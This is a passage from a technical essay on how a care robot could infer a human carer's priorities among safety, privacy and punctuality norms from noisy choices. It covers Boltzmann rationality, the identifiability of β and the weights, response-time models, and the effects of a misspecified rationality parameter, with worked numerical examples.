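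Learning α would not fix the poor fit to his actual counts. P-S-T and S-T-P each move two norms by one place, so they are at distance 2 whatever α is, and the predicted rates for S over P and P over T remain equal. To predict different rates for different neighbouring pairs, a model needs a parameter tied to particular norms or places, as in Plackett-Luce or the generalised Mallows model.

Ragain and Ugander replaced Luce's rule at each step with richer choice models in which the odds between two items can depend on what else is available. These models predicted held-out rankings of food preferences, elections, car races and search results better than either standard model. They improved on Plackett-Luce mainly after first place, and predicted the top item about as well. That is a reason to use the simpler Plackett-Luce model for a robot that mostly needs to know which norm the carer puts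 first. However, the rankings came largely from different people or different races, and one person's changes from day to day may follow a different pattern.

### Several conflicts in one session

To distinguish a fresh ordering from noisy comparisons, the robot needs *sessions*, which are periods, such as a morning, when the carer meets several conflicts and keeps any ordering he has adopted. The table compares three kinds of morning, using the fitted Plackett-Luce strengths. Its last column gives how many mornings it would take for the evidence that the carer keeps one ordering all morning to average 20 to 1, if he does.

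| Conflicts in one morning | One ordering all morning | New noise in each choice | Mornings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against P, twice | Same choice both times | Same choice on 68% of mornings | 6 |
| All three pairs, once each | Never a cycle | A cycle on 11% of mornings | 21 |
| S against P, then P against T | After keeping P over S, keeps P over T 92% of the time | Keeps P over T 70% of the time | 85 |

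If the noise account is true, the robot may find out sooner. Two different choices between S and P on the same morning refute a fixed ordering, and this first happens on about the third morning on average. The first cycle takes about nine mornings to appear.

Repeating the same conflict is the quickest test but the easiest to misread, because a man who stayed out of the bathroom at eight o'clock may stay out at nine merely from habit. The third kind of morning is slower but avoids this problem because the second conflict is different. If privacy beat safety at eight, a fixed ordering makes it likely that privacy will also beat punctuality at nine, a choice that habit would not explain. Something else that morning might explain it, such as a visitor in the house who makes him more careful of the patient's dignity. A fresh ordering is one way to describe such an influence, but if the robot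 can observe the visitor, it should include the visitor in the model before attributing anything to chance.

Both accounts can be partly true. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) gives each user a hidden ordering and includes an error parameter ε for pairwise choices. A user's choices must all fit one ordering if ε = 0, but may contradict one another if ε is above 0. To apply this to the carer, we can treat each morning as a separate user, with a new ordering and a chance ε that any one choice goes against it.

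Repeated conflicts then separate the two sources of variation. If the carer faces S against P twice in a morning, his choices agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$, whichever norm he ranked higher. Suppose they agree on 90 per cent of mornings. Then ε is about 5 per cent, and if he keeps S 80 per cent of the time overall, he must rank S above P on about 84 per cent of mornings. Most of his reversals would come from a different ordering and the rest from slips. On mornings with all three conflicts, cycles would occur with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, also about 5 per cent, so their observed frequency provides a check on the estimate of ε.

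All of this depends on choosing the right session length. If the carer's ordering lasts an hour, two conflicts at opposite ends of a morning will look like independent noise. The robot could estimate the right length by comparing the carer's choices in pairs of identical conflicts separated by different intervals. Under pure noise, the choices would agree 68 per cent of the time at every interval. If each ordering lasts for a while before changing, agreement would be high for conflicts a few minutes apart and fall towards 68 per cent as the interval grew.

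## What the data can fix about temperature and priority

With more sessions, the robot would learn how long an ordering lasts, but it would never learn how strongly the carer feels about his norms. In a Boltzmann model, as with Bradley-Terry scores, the strength of his priorities and the consistency of his choices affect his behaviour only in combination. Unlimited data of a given kind *identify* a parameter if they determine its value uniquely. The carer's choices do not identify β or any single norm weight, but with the right conflicts they do identify the ratios between weights.

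### β multiplies every weight

When the patient stands up in the bathroom, the log odds that the carer goes in are $\beta(w_S-w_P)$. Multiplying both weights by a constant $k$ and dividing $\beta$ by $k$ leaves the log odds unchanged. The same holds for whole trajectories, where $\beta$ multiplies a weighted sum of violations.

For maximum causal entropy it is less obvious, because β also appears inside the soft value. Multiplying both equations for the soft cost by β gives

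$$\beta K_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\beta c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\beta V(s')],\qquad \beta V(s)=-\ln\sum_a e^{-\beta K_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}.$$

The term $\beta c(s,a)$ contains the weights only as products $\beta w_i$. The calculation works backwards from the last step, and every quantity it produces, including the action probabilities, also contains the weights only in these products.

Two different carers can therefore produce the same record of choices. One is nearly indifferent but careful, with weights of 0.24 for S and 0.10 for P and a β of 10. The other cares a great deal but is erratic, with weights of 4.8 and 2.0 and a β of 0.5. Both go into the bathroom 80 per cent of the time. A prior can favour one of them, but observing more choices will not change their relative probability. If the learner initially treats the careful carer as three times as likely as the erratic one, it will still do so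 after a thousand occasions.

A robot that only has to resolve the carer's conflicts as he would on balance doesn't need to know the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour has the lowest violation cost. The scale matters if the robot must weigh his norms against something else, such as wear on its own motors or a second carer's norms.

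### Weight ratios from graded violations

The carer breaks exactly one norm by one unit in each of his thirty choices, so the choices fix only the differences between the weights, not their ratios. Weights of 3.2, 1.8 and 1 for S, P and T fit the record at β = 1, and so do 2.4, 1.0 and 0.2. Safety is about three times as important as punctuality under the first set and twelve times as important under the second.

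Conflicts in which the amounts differ remove this ambiguity. Suppose the programmer rewords P so that each minute the carer spends in the occupied bathroom counts as one unit, and S so that each minute the patient stands alone counts as one unit. She always stands for one minute. On some days steadying her keeps the carer inside for one minute, and on others for three, because he has to bring in a bulky walking frame and take it out again. He goes in on 80 per cent of the one-minute days and 35 per cent of the three-minute days. Then

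$$\beta(w_S-w_P)=\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}=1.39,\qquad \beta(w_S-3w_P)=\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}=-0.62.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2\beta w_P=2.01$, so $\beta w_P$ is 1.00 and $\beta w_S$ is 2.39. Dividing $\beta w_S$ by $\beta w_P$ cancels β and gives $w_S/w_P=2.4$.

This ratio is also the carer's break-even point. He would be equally likely to go in or stay out if steadying her took 2.4 minutes. The product $\beta w_P$ determines how sharply his rate of going in falls as the visit gets longer, so a steep fall could come from a high β or a large weight on privacy.

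The estimate of the ratio is fairly rough with realistic amounts of data. If the robot saw twenty days of each kind, with 16 entries on the short days and 7 on the long ones, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.6 to 3.6.

It also depends on the assumption that three minutes inside are three times as bad as one. If the embarrassment comes mostly at the start, three minutes may be only twice as bad, and the same rates then give a ratio of 1.7. Detecting the error requires a third duration, because two weights can always fit the rates at two durations. Under the linear assumption, he should go in on 59 per cent of days when the visit takes two minutes.

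### Choosing a unit

A learner can report a value for β only after choosing a unit for the weights. Here are four conventions applied to the same carer:

| Convention | β | Weight of S | Weight of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | 3.39 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Squared weights sum to one (unit length) | 2.59 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| P fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 1 |
| S fixed at 1 | 2.39 | 1 | 0.42 |

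Every row gives the same predictions, so a β of 3.39 from one study and 1.00 from another may describe equally consistent people. Even under one convention, β depends on which norms are listed and on the units used to count violations. When the weights sum to one, adding T to the list, with the 70 per cent rate for P over T, raises β from 3.39 to 3.55. When the weight of P is fixed at 1, counting violations in seconds instead of minutes lowers β from 1.00 to 0.017.

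The convention causes more trouble in comparisons between people, because who appears more consistent can depend on it. Suppose a second carer has $\beta w_S$ and $\beta w_P$ both equal to 1.5. The first carer has the higher β if $w_S$ is fixed at 1 (2.39 against 1.5), but the second has the higher β if $w_P$ is fixed at 1 (1.5 against 1.00). Comparing how often each carer makes a given choice in a specified conflict avoids this problem. On one-minute days the first carer departs from his usual choice 20 per cent of the time, whereas the second goes in half the time. On three-minute days the first departs from his usual choice 35 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent.

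### What a consistent person would hide

A carer who never reversed himself would reveal less about his weights. Suppose he went in on every one-minute day and stayed out on every three-minute day. The ratio of his weights would then lie somewhere between 1 and 3, and the robot could narrow it down only by watching him at intermediate durations. If every violation were a single unit, he would reveal only the order of his weights, not how far apart they were. Weights of 1.2, 1.1 and 1 would fit his behaviour as well as weights of 1,000, 10 and 1.

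Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who compares fragments of behaviour. If the comparisons have Boltzmann noise with a known β, unlimited data determine the reward for every possible transition between states. Without noise, the data determine the reward at best up to multiplication by a positive constant, and in some environments only up to any change that preserves the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero.

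They warn that the advantage of noisy data depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The form hardly matters for rates near the middle of the range. Replacing the double exponential disturbances behind Luce's rule with normal ones changes the carer's ratio only from 2.38 to 2.37. The form matters more near certainty. Under Luce's rule, a rate of 99 per cent implies a gap 3.3 times as large as a rate of 80 per cent does, but with normal disturbances it is only 2.8 times as large.

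Even a perfectly consistent person can reveal how far apart the norms' weights are through choices between risks. The carer could be asked to choose between definitely spending a minute in the bathroom and accepting some probability that the patient stands alone for a minute. If he minimises expected violation cost, he goes in once that probability passes $w_P/w_S$, or 42 per cent. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over such gambles fix the relative sizes of rewards but leave a positive multiplier free. The method requires him to weigh risks by their expected cost, but a cautious man might go in at 10 per cent.

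### Why Mallows has no such problem

The Mallows model counts the pairs that are out of order relative to the reference ordering, and this count cannot be rescaled to offset a change in the dispersion φ. If the carer keeps S over P 80 per cent of the time and the two are neighbours in his reference ordering, φ is 0.25. Unlimited data therefore identify φ and the reference ordering separately, as long as the learner knows which norms he ranks and φ is below 1. At φ = 1, every reference ordering fits equally well.

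The model avoids the confound by leaving strength out. The careful carer who is nearly indifferent and the erratic one who cares a great deal would have the same φ if their orderings varied equally often, and nothing else in the model could distinguish them. The confound would return if a learner gave each pair of norms its own weight in the distance, because the exponent would then be a noise parameter multiplied by a sum of weights, as in the Boltzmann models.

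### What a policy determines about a reward

A learner without a list of norms has to infer a reward for every transition, so the data leave more than the scale undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given β, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change, and that the same is true of a maximum causal entropy policy.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

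$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Under potential shaping, a person gains reward on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Suppose the potential Φ is 5 at the bathroom door and zero elsewhere, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Arriving at the door adds 4.95 to the carer's reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is 4.95 when discounted to the time of arrival, so the detour gains nothing. If the carer starts at the door, he loses 5 whatever he does next. A learner could conclude that he likes arriving at the door when he is indifferent to it. Adding a constant to all three weights in the thirty-choice record is a simple case of potential shaping, since it changes the value of both options by the same amount.

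The second change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible next states without changing its expected value. In the medicine example, fetching has an expected reward of −1.6 because there is an even chance that the patient stands up alone, which has a reward of −3.2. The expected reward would be the same if the carer assigned −3.2 to her staying seated and 0 to her standing. The learner cannot infer from his decisions about fetching which of these outcomes he wants to avoid.

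Neither ambiguity matters while circumstances stay the same, because all the rewards that fit the policy rank every policy identically. In another home, those rewards can rank policies differently. If a less steady patient stands up with probability 0.9, fetching has an expected penalty of 2.88 under the true reward and 0.32 under the swapped one. Waiting has a penalty of 1, so a robot with the true reward waits and a robot with the swapped reward leaves her. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight change in the probabilities is enough to cause this problem, and that a change in the discount factor causes a similar one.

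Starting from known norms removes most of this freedom. If the formula for S defines standing alone as the violation, the learner cannot move the penalty to sitting down. Some ambiguity can remain when two norms are always violated together. If the carer never enters an occupied bathroom without also breaking a rule against interrupting the patient, the learner can infer only the sum of the two weights from his choices.

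The theorem assumes that β is known, so an unknown β adds a free multiplier to the list. Skalse and Abate note that scaling the reward is equivalent to scaling β, so a learner with the wrong β but an otherwise correct model and unlimited data gets the reward wrong only by a constant factor.

These results also assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a cost or benefit by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a cost or benefit $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its full size, and a person's plans can change merely because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, exercise that costs 16 and a later benefit of 30. With $k=1$, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset. Once the person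 has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

They prove that in nearly all environments of bounded length, such a person's behaviour is consistent with rewards that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. A carer who means to go in promptly and then hesitates at the door may be discounting in this way. If so, fitting a larger noise parameter would misdescribe him, and even unlimited observations of his behaviour would not settle what an exponentially discounting robot should do on his behalf.

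### Response times

How long the carer takes to decide could help to separate strength from consistency. The usual model of such times in psychology is the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards one option at a rate $v$, the difference in utility, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person decides when the evidence reaches either $b$ or $-b$. A larger $b$ means a more cautious person, who is slower and more consistent. With the variance of the noise fixed at 1 per second,

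$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that ignoring the decision times leaves exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with $2b$ in the role of β. Choices alone therefore determine only the product $bv$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also uses the fact that the difference between the shares of the two choices, divided by the mean decision time, equals $v/b$. A learner can recover both $b$ and $v$ from the product and the quotient.

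Suppose the carer keeps S over P 80 per cent of the time and takes 3 seconds on average to decide. The product $bv$ is half of 1.39, or 0.69, and the quotient $v/b$ is (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2. The utility difference is then 0.37 and β is 3.7. A second carer who makes the same choices but takes 12 seconds has a utility difference of 0.19 and a β of 7.4. He cares half as much about which norm he keeps and is twice as careful in deciding, but this difference can't be inferred from the choices alone because both carers choose S equally often.

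Decision times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. If the carer chooses S ten times out of ten, the maximum likelihood estimate of the score gap is infinite, but if he took 2 seconds on average, the estimate of $v/b$ is 0.5. Finding $v$ itself would still require estimating his caution, $b$, from a conflict in which he doesn't always choose the same way.

Response times set the scale only relative to the noise in the evidence. Doubling the drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise together changes neither the choices nor the times. Fixing the noise at 1 is therefore another convention, and comparing how much two people care on this scale assumes that their evidence is equally noisy.

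A robot would also have to know when the decision began. If the carer spent 2 of his 3 seconds hearing the patient and turning round, his decision took 1 second, and the estimates change to a utility difference of 0.64 and a β of 2.1. The 2024 paper found that not knowing this extra time had little effect on finding a person's favourite option, but that is much easier than finding the scale. Its tests also used choices and times simulated from models fitted to three human datasets, so the tests could not show whether the model describes people accurately.

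In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) tested the model on real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. They fitted it to 100 choices from each participant and used it to predict 40 more, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Adding response times improved the predictions and gave higher estimates of participants' patience than choices alone did. About 95 per cent of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. The model's distribution would put roughly 70 to 85 per cent in that range, so the model probably overstates how much response times vary.

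*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data for a different purpose. It considers many anonymous people who each make one choice and are all equally cautious, to an unknown degree. Choices alone cannot identify the average utility difference in this case, but the researchers prove that choices combined with response times can.

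The same mathematics applies to one carer whose priorities change from day to day. Suppose $b$ is 1 and his utility difference is 0.2 on half of his days and 2.2 on the rest. The average is 1.2, but a Bradley-Terry fit to his pooled choices would give 0.67 even if the learner knew $b$, because he makes nearly the same choice every time on the days when the difference is 2.2.

With simulated data, the new estimator approached the true average as the sample grew, while the choice-only estimator levelled off at the wrong value. On data from 98 human participants, the new method's cosine similarity to the target (1 is a perfect match) reached about 0.998, against about 0.993 for choices alone. This test could compare only the relative sizes of the preferences because nobody knew their true scale, so the evidence that response times recover a scale comes from theory and simulation. The researchers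 also acknowledge that caution may vary over time, as it surely would for a carer who is rushed on some mornings.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on much weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, treating a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference, and compares times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one person. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data, and shuffling the times removed the benefit. A learner with a single carer already has the kind of group the paper recommends. But the order of the times has no unit, so the method can improve the estimated distances between norms but cannot fix their scale.

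### Ratings and known stakes

Asking the carer how confident he was may add nothing. If he reports the probability that he made the better choice, and he knows himself well, he will say 80 per cent in the S-P conflict. That figure depends on β times the difference in weight, which the robot has already learned from his choices. To add information, a rating has to measure importance directly, for example by asking how bad each violation would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

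Suppose he rates a minute of standing alone 8 and a minute in the bathroom 4. The 4-point gap gives a β of 1.39/4 = 0.35 per point. This assumes that points are proportional to weights, which can be tested with graded violations. The ratings imply a ratio of 2 and his behaviour implied 2.4, a difference within the margin of error for twenty days of each kind. This test does not establish whether another carer's 8 means the same as his. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe how participants in food choice experiments have long rated each item before choosing between pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that explicit ratings of strength take extra effort and that people have trouble judging their own preferences.

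A reference task would measure the carer's consistency when the stakes are known. Suppose he picks the better paid of two otherwise identical errands 80 per cent of the time when the difference is £1. His β is then 1.39 per pound. If the same β applied at the bathroom door, the difference between violating S and violating P would be worth £1 to him. That is a large assumption, because he may be much more or much less consistent when choosing errands at a desk than when a patient is about to fall.

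Adding the known stake to the conflict avoids this assumption. If a £2 charge lowered his rate of going in from 80 to 65 per cent, the log odds would fall by 0.77, so his β at the door would be 0.38 per pound. The difference between the two violations would then be worth about £3.60. Nobody should charge a carer for steadying a patient, but he could answer hypothetical questions about such a charge. The result would then depend on whether he answers as he would act, and on whether putting a price on privacy changes how much it matters to him.

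## When the temperature is wrong or changes between occasions

Choices alone cannot separate β from the norm weights, so many learners assume a value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier methods often left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of human feedback. A learner using the Mallows model can preset φ in the same way. Depending on the case, the assumed value may have no effect on the inferred priorities or may determine them.

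### A preset β with weights that sum to one

A wrong β only rescales the weights, so it does little harm if their size is unconstrained. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong constant β still ranks all policies correctly in the environment that its data came from.

Some learners also fix the size of the weights, for instance by making them sum to one as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. The weights can then no longer absorb the error by shrinking or growing, so their ratio changes instead. Suppose the robot knows only that the carer goes into the bathroom 80 per cent of the time when either choice breaks one norm by one unit. Then $\beta(w_S-w_P)=1.39$ and $w_S+w_P=1$, which gives

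$$w_S=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1.39}{\beta}\right).$$

The table shows what four learners would infer. The last column gives the longest time each learner would spend in the bathroom to save the patient from standing alone for one minute.

| Preset β | Weight of S | Weight of P | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.3 minutes |
| 3.39 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.5 minutes |
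| 1.39 | 1.00 | 0 | no limit |

All four learners rank safety above privacy and reproduce the 80 per cent, but their choices differ when a visit takes three minutes. For the learner with β = 10, the penalty is 3 × 0.43 = 1.29 for going in and 0.57 for staying out, so it stays out. The learner with β = 1.39 gives privacy no weight, so it would go in even if the visit took three hours. If β is below 1.39, no weights can reproduce the 80 per cent. At β = 1, even a weight of 1 for safety and 0 for privacy predicts only 73 per cent.

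This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the environment where the learner watched the carer, because a three-minute visit is a new kind of conflict. If the robot had also seen the carer go in on 35 per cent of three-minute days, the preset β would matter much less. With equal numbers of short and three-minute visits, the best-fitting ratio of $w_S$ to $w_P$ is 2.6 at β = 10 and 2.3 at β = 1.39, both close to the true 2.4. A wrong β would then fit the carer's choices poorly. A β of 10 predicts that he goes in on 99 per cent of short visits and 26 per cent of three-minute ones, and a β of 1.39 predicts 64 and 43 per cent.

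### Guessing too high and guessing too low

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a preset β matters when the size of the reward is fixed. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the learner inferred the reward for landing on each of four colours, four numbers that always formed a vector of length 1. One learner assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β in a calibration phase, from five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards. A third knew the true β. Each then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

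The measure was *regret*, which is 0 if a robot that acts on the inferred reward does as well as one that knows the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour. When people chose very noisily, the learner that estimated β did much better than the one that used the default of β = 1, and about as well as the one that knew β. The default did little harm when people were more consistent than it assumed. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a learner without a good estimate should underestimate β rather than overestimate it.

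They give three reasons for the asymmetry. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The learner also becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, whether or not the confidence is justified. And if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially in the assumed β. Writing $\hat\beta$ for the assumed value, $c$ for the choice the person made and $c^*$ for a better one,

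$$P(c\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\ \le\ e^{-\hat\beta\,(r^*(c^*)-r^*(c))}.$$

In the carer's case, suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that S outweighs P by 0.41 or that P outweighs S by 0.41. The first is true, and his β is 3.39, so he keeps S 80 per cent of the time. The robot starts with even odds and sees one choice. If it assumes β = 10, it becomes 98 per cent sure that he gives more weight to whichever norm he kept. It would be 80 per cent sure with the correct β and 60 per cent sure with β = 1.

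We can score these beliefs by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the robot gives to the truth. The average is 0.50 with the correct β, 0.59 with β = 1 and 0.84 with β = 10. A robot that ignored the choice and stayed at even odds would score 0.69, so assuming a β above about 8 is worse than learning nothing, but no underestimate is that bad. Overestimating β does the most harm when the robot has seen few choices. After ten choices, the majority favours S in 97 per cent of records, so the overconfident robot is usually confident of the right answer.

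*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer method. The experiment simulated demonstrators in gridworlds at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and tested the learner on each demonstrator with each of the four values as its assumed β. Over 30 repetitions with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it.

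The advice to guess β low has a limit, because Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β made the inferred reward numbers less accurate, even though the resulting behaviour remained good. This matters for norm weights because a robot may need them for conflicts it has never seen. In the table above, the learner with β = 1.39 underestimates the carer's consistency and infers that no invasion of privacy could ever matter.

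### Averaging over β

A learner that doesn't know β can assign a probability to each of several values and average its conclusions over them. Ghosal and colleagues suggest a related method, fitting β to ordinary choices by averaging over the unknown reward, but their experiments use the calibration phase instead. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves estimating β jointly with the rest of the model to future work.

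Suppose the robot starts by treating β values of 1.39, 3.39 and 10 as equally likely, and does the same for every division of the total weight between S and P. It then sees the carer keep S on eight of ten occasions. Its average estimate of S's weight is now 0.80 if β is 1.39, 0.72 if β is 3.39 and 0.58 if β is 10. The probabilities of these β values become 45, 41 and 14 per cent, so the overall average is 0.74.

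For a three-minute visit, the expected loss is 3 × 0.264 = 0.79 for going in and 0.74 for staying out. The robot would stay out, but the difference is small enough that it has good reason to ask the carer. A robot with a single preset β would have had no reason to ask, because the margin would have been wide. It would stay out at β = 10 and go in at β = 1.39.

Averaging has not identified β, however. β = 10 lost probability because most divisions of the weight would then imply near-perfect consistency, making an eight-to-two record unlikely. This depends on the prior over the weights. With a prior that favoured nearly equal weights, the same ten choices could have raised the probability of β = 10.

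### Mistakes that no β describes

In a Boltzmann model, the better choice is the more frequent one at any positive β, but real mistakes can consistently favour the worse choice. In the earlier medicine example, with weights of 3.2 for S and 1 for T, fetching has an expected cost of 1.6 and waiting has a cost of 1. If the carer notices the late dose but never thinks about the risk that the patient stands up alone, fetching appears free to him, and with β = 1 he fetches 73 per cent of the time.

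A learner that assumes he considers the risk he usually takes will wrongly infer that he is indifferent to the patient's safety, when he is actually shortsighted. With β = 1 and a weight of 1 for T, only a weight of zero for S gives 73 per cent. Changing β can't repair this, because for any positive β, a majority for fetching implies that S has less than twice the weight of T, when the true ratio is 3.2.

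In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the effect of such errors. They simulated people who were shortsighted, optimistic, loss-averse or overconfident of their control over events, among other biases, by altering the equation a planner uses to evaluate its options. The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner either knew the bias or assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise increased the log loss so much that the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

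A learner that modelled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner that confused two kinds of shortsightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one that ignored shortsightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that a known bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving task with four possible rewards, the learner's log loss was 0.690 when the driver planned three steps ahead and 1.383 when the driver planned seven. Guessing evenly among the four rewards gives 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under every reward, so his behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward he had.

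Ghosal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Boltzmann models, partly because they let β fall to fit the biased behaviour. For simulated demonstrators who were both shortsighted and overly influenced by the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. Some of the damage that Chan and colleagues measured may come from their high preset β, because a lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from behaviour that it models incorrectly.

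Estimating β brought no improvement, however, for optimistic demonstrators, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. At extreme levels of optimism or shortsightedness, every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one. Boltzmann models closely reproduced the behaviour of extremely shortsighted people but still led to worse inferences than the correct model did.

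Skalse and Abate describe exactly which errors a Boltzmann model tolerates. If the learner only has to find the person's best policy, the model works for anyone who gives every action some probability and the best action the highest probability in every state, even if the amount of noise differs from state to state. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value for a constant β. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal person tolerates no error, even when it needs only the best policy. A maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong noise parameter, but it can predict that a worse action is the most frequent, so it lacks the Boltzmann model's broad guarantee for finding the best policy.

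In their later analysis, Skalse and Abate measure errors by degree and find that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to an inferred reward opposite to the true one. But the proof depends on people who hardly care which option they choose. If the carer keeps S 51 per cent of the time and the robot records 49, it infers the reverse of his priorities. If he keeps S 80 per cent of the time, the record would have to be much further off for the robot to make that mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding near-indifferent people by assuming some minimum size for the reward.

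### Calm and hurried sessions

Using a single β for all occasions can put norms in the wrong order even when the carer's weights never change. A second carer has weights of 2.2 for safety (S), 1.6 for privacy (P) and 1 for punctuality (T). When he chooses between privacy and punctuality, the patient is sitting safely, so he has time to think and his β is 3. When he chooses between safety and punctuality, she is already on her feet, so he decides in a hurry and his β is 0.5. The robot has never seen him choose between safety and privacy.

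| Conflict | True gap in weight | β | Log odds | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over T, calm | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| S over T, hurried | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 65% |

A learner with one β treats the log odds as distances on a common scale. It places P 1.8 above T and S only 0.6 above T, so it ranks privacy above safety. If the patient stands up in the bathroom, the learner predicts that the carer will stay outside 77 per cent of the time. In fact he would go in 57 per cent of the time when hurried and 86 per cent when calm. More data make the mistake worse, and after 100 occasions of each conflict the learner would assign the wrong order a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

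The learner gets the order of S and P wrong whenever the ratio of the calm β to the hurried β is larger than the ratio of the gap for S to the gap for P. Here the first ratio is six and the second is two. Skalse and Abate's results explain why the learner can make this mistake and still predict the majority choice correctly in both conflicts it has seen. Varying noise doesn't change the best policy in those conflicts, but it distorts the comparison of how much each norm matters, which the robot needs for the new conflict.

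Seeing the missing conflict may not be enough to correct the ranking. If the robot also saw S against P in hurried sessions, as often as the other two conflicts, Bradley-Terry would still rank P first, because P would win more conflicts in total. The rates would at least show a problem, because the carer would favour S over P 57 per cent of the time and P over T 86 per cent, but S over T only 65 per cent, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

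The learner would avoid the error if it gave each kind of session its own β and kept the weights the same, provided that one conflict occurs in both kinds. Suppose the robot also sees P conflict with T when the carer is hurried, and he keeps P 57 per cent of the time. The log odds are then 0.3 instead of 1.8, so β must be one sixth as large in hurried sessions. In those sessions, S is 0.6 above T and P is 0.3 above it, so the learner can tell that safety comes first.

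Hurried choices are so noisy that this comparison would need about 360 occasions of each conflict to establish the order at the usual 95 per cent level. Ten occasions of S against P in calm sessions would establish it equally well. A robot that could choose would therefore do better to ask the carer about the bathroom when he is calm than to watch him rush for another year, although his answers might differ from what he would do at the door.

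One session contains few choices, so its own estimate of β will be poor. A *hierarchical* model assumes that the values for different sessions come from one distribution, which the learner estimates from all the sessions together. Suppose that $\ln\beta$ varies between sessions with mean $m$ and standard deviation $r$, and that the choices in session $j$, taken alone, give an estimate $b_j$ of $\ln\beta_j$ with standard error $e_j$. The combined estimate is approximately

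$$\ln\beta_j\approx\frac{b_j/e_j^2+m/r^2}{1/e_j^2+1/r^2}.$$

If the carer's typical β is 2, with $r=0.5$, and one morning's choices give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.8, the combined estimate is 1.35. With five times as many choices that morning, it would be 0.80. The shared distribution stops the robot from treating a few odd choices as a sign that the carer has become erratic.

The shared distribution cannot replace the overlapping conflict. If the robot sees P against T only in calm sessions and S against T only in hurried ones, the choices don't show how β differs between the two kinds of session. The model would then assign both kinds similar values, close to the typical one, and again rank privacy above safety. The robot can avoid this if it has other evidence of hurry, such as how fast the carer moves or whether an alarm is sounding.

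*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses outside information of this kind when training language models on people's preferences between answers. It lowers β for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely to distort the person's judgment, so those comparisons influence the inferred reward less. The method depends on correctly predicting where judgment is unreliable. If a robot wrongly treated the carer as erratic whenever the patient stands up, it would discount the carer's best evidence about safety.

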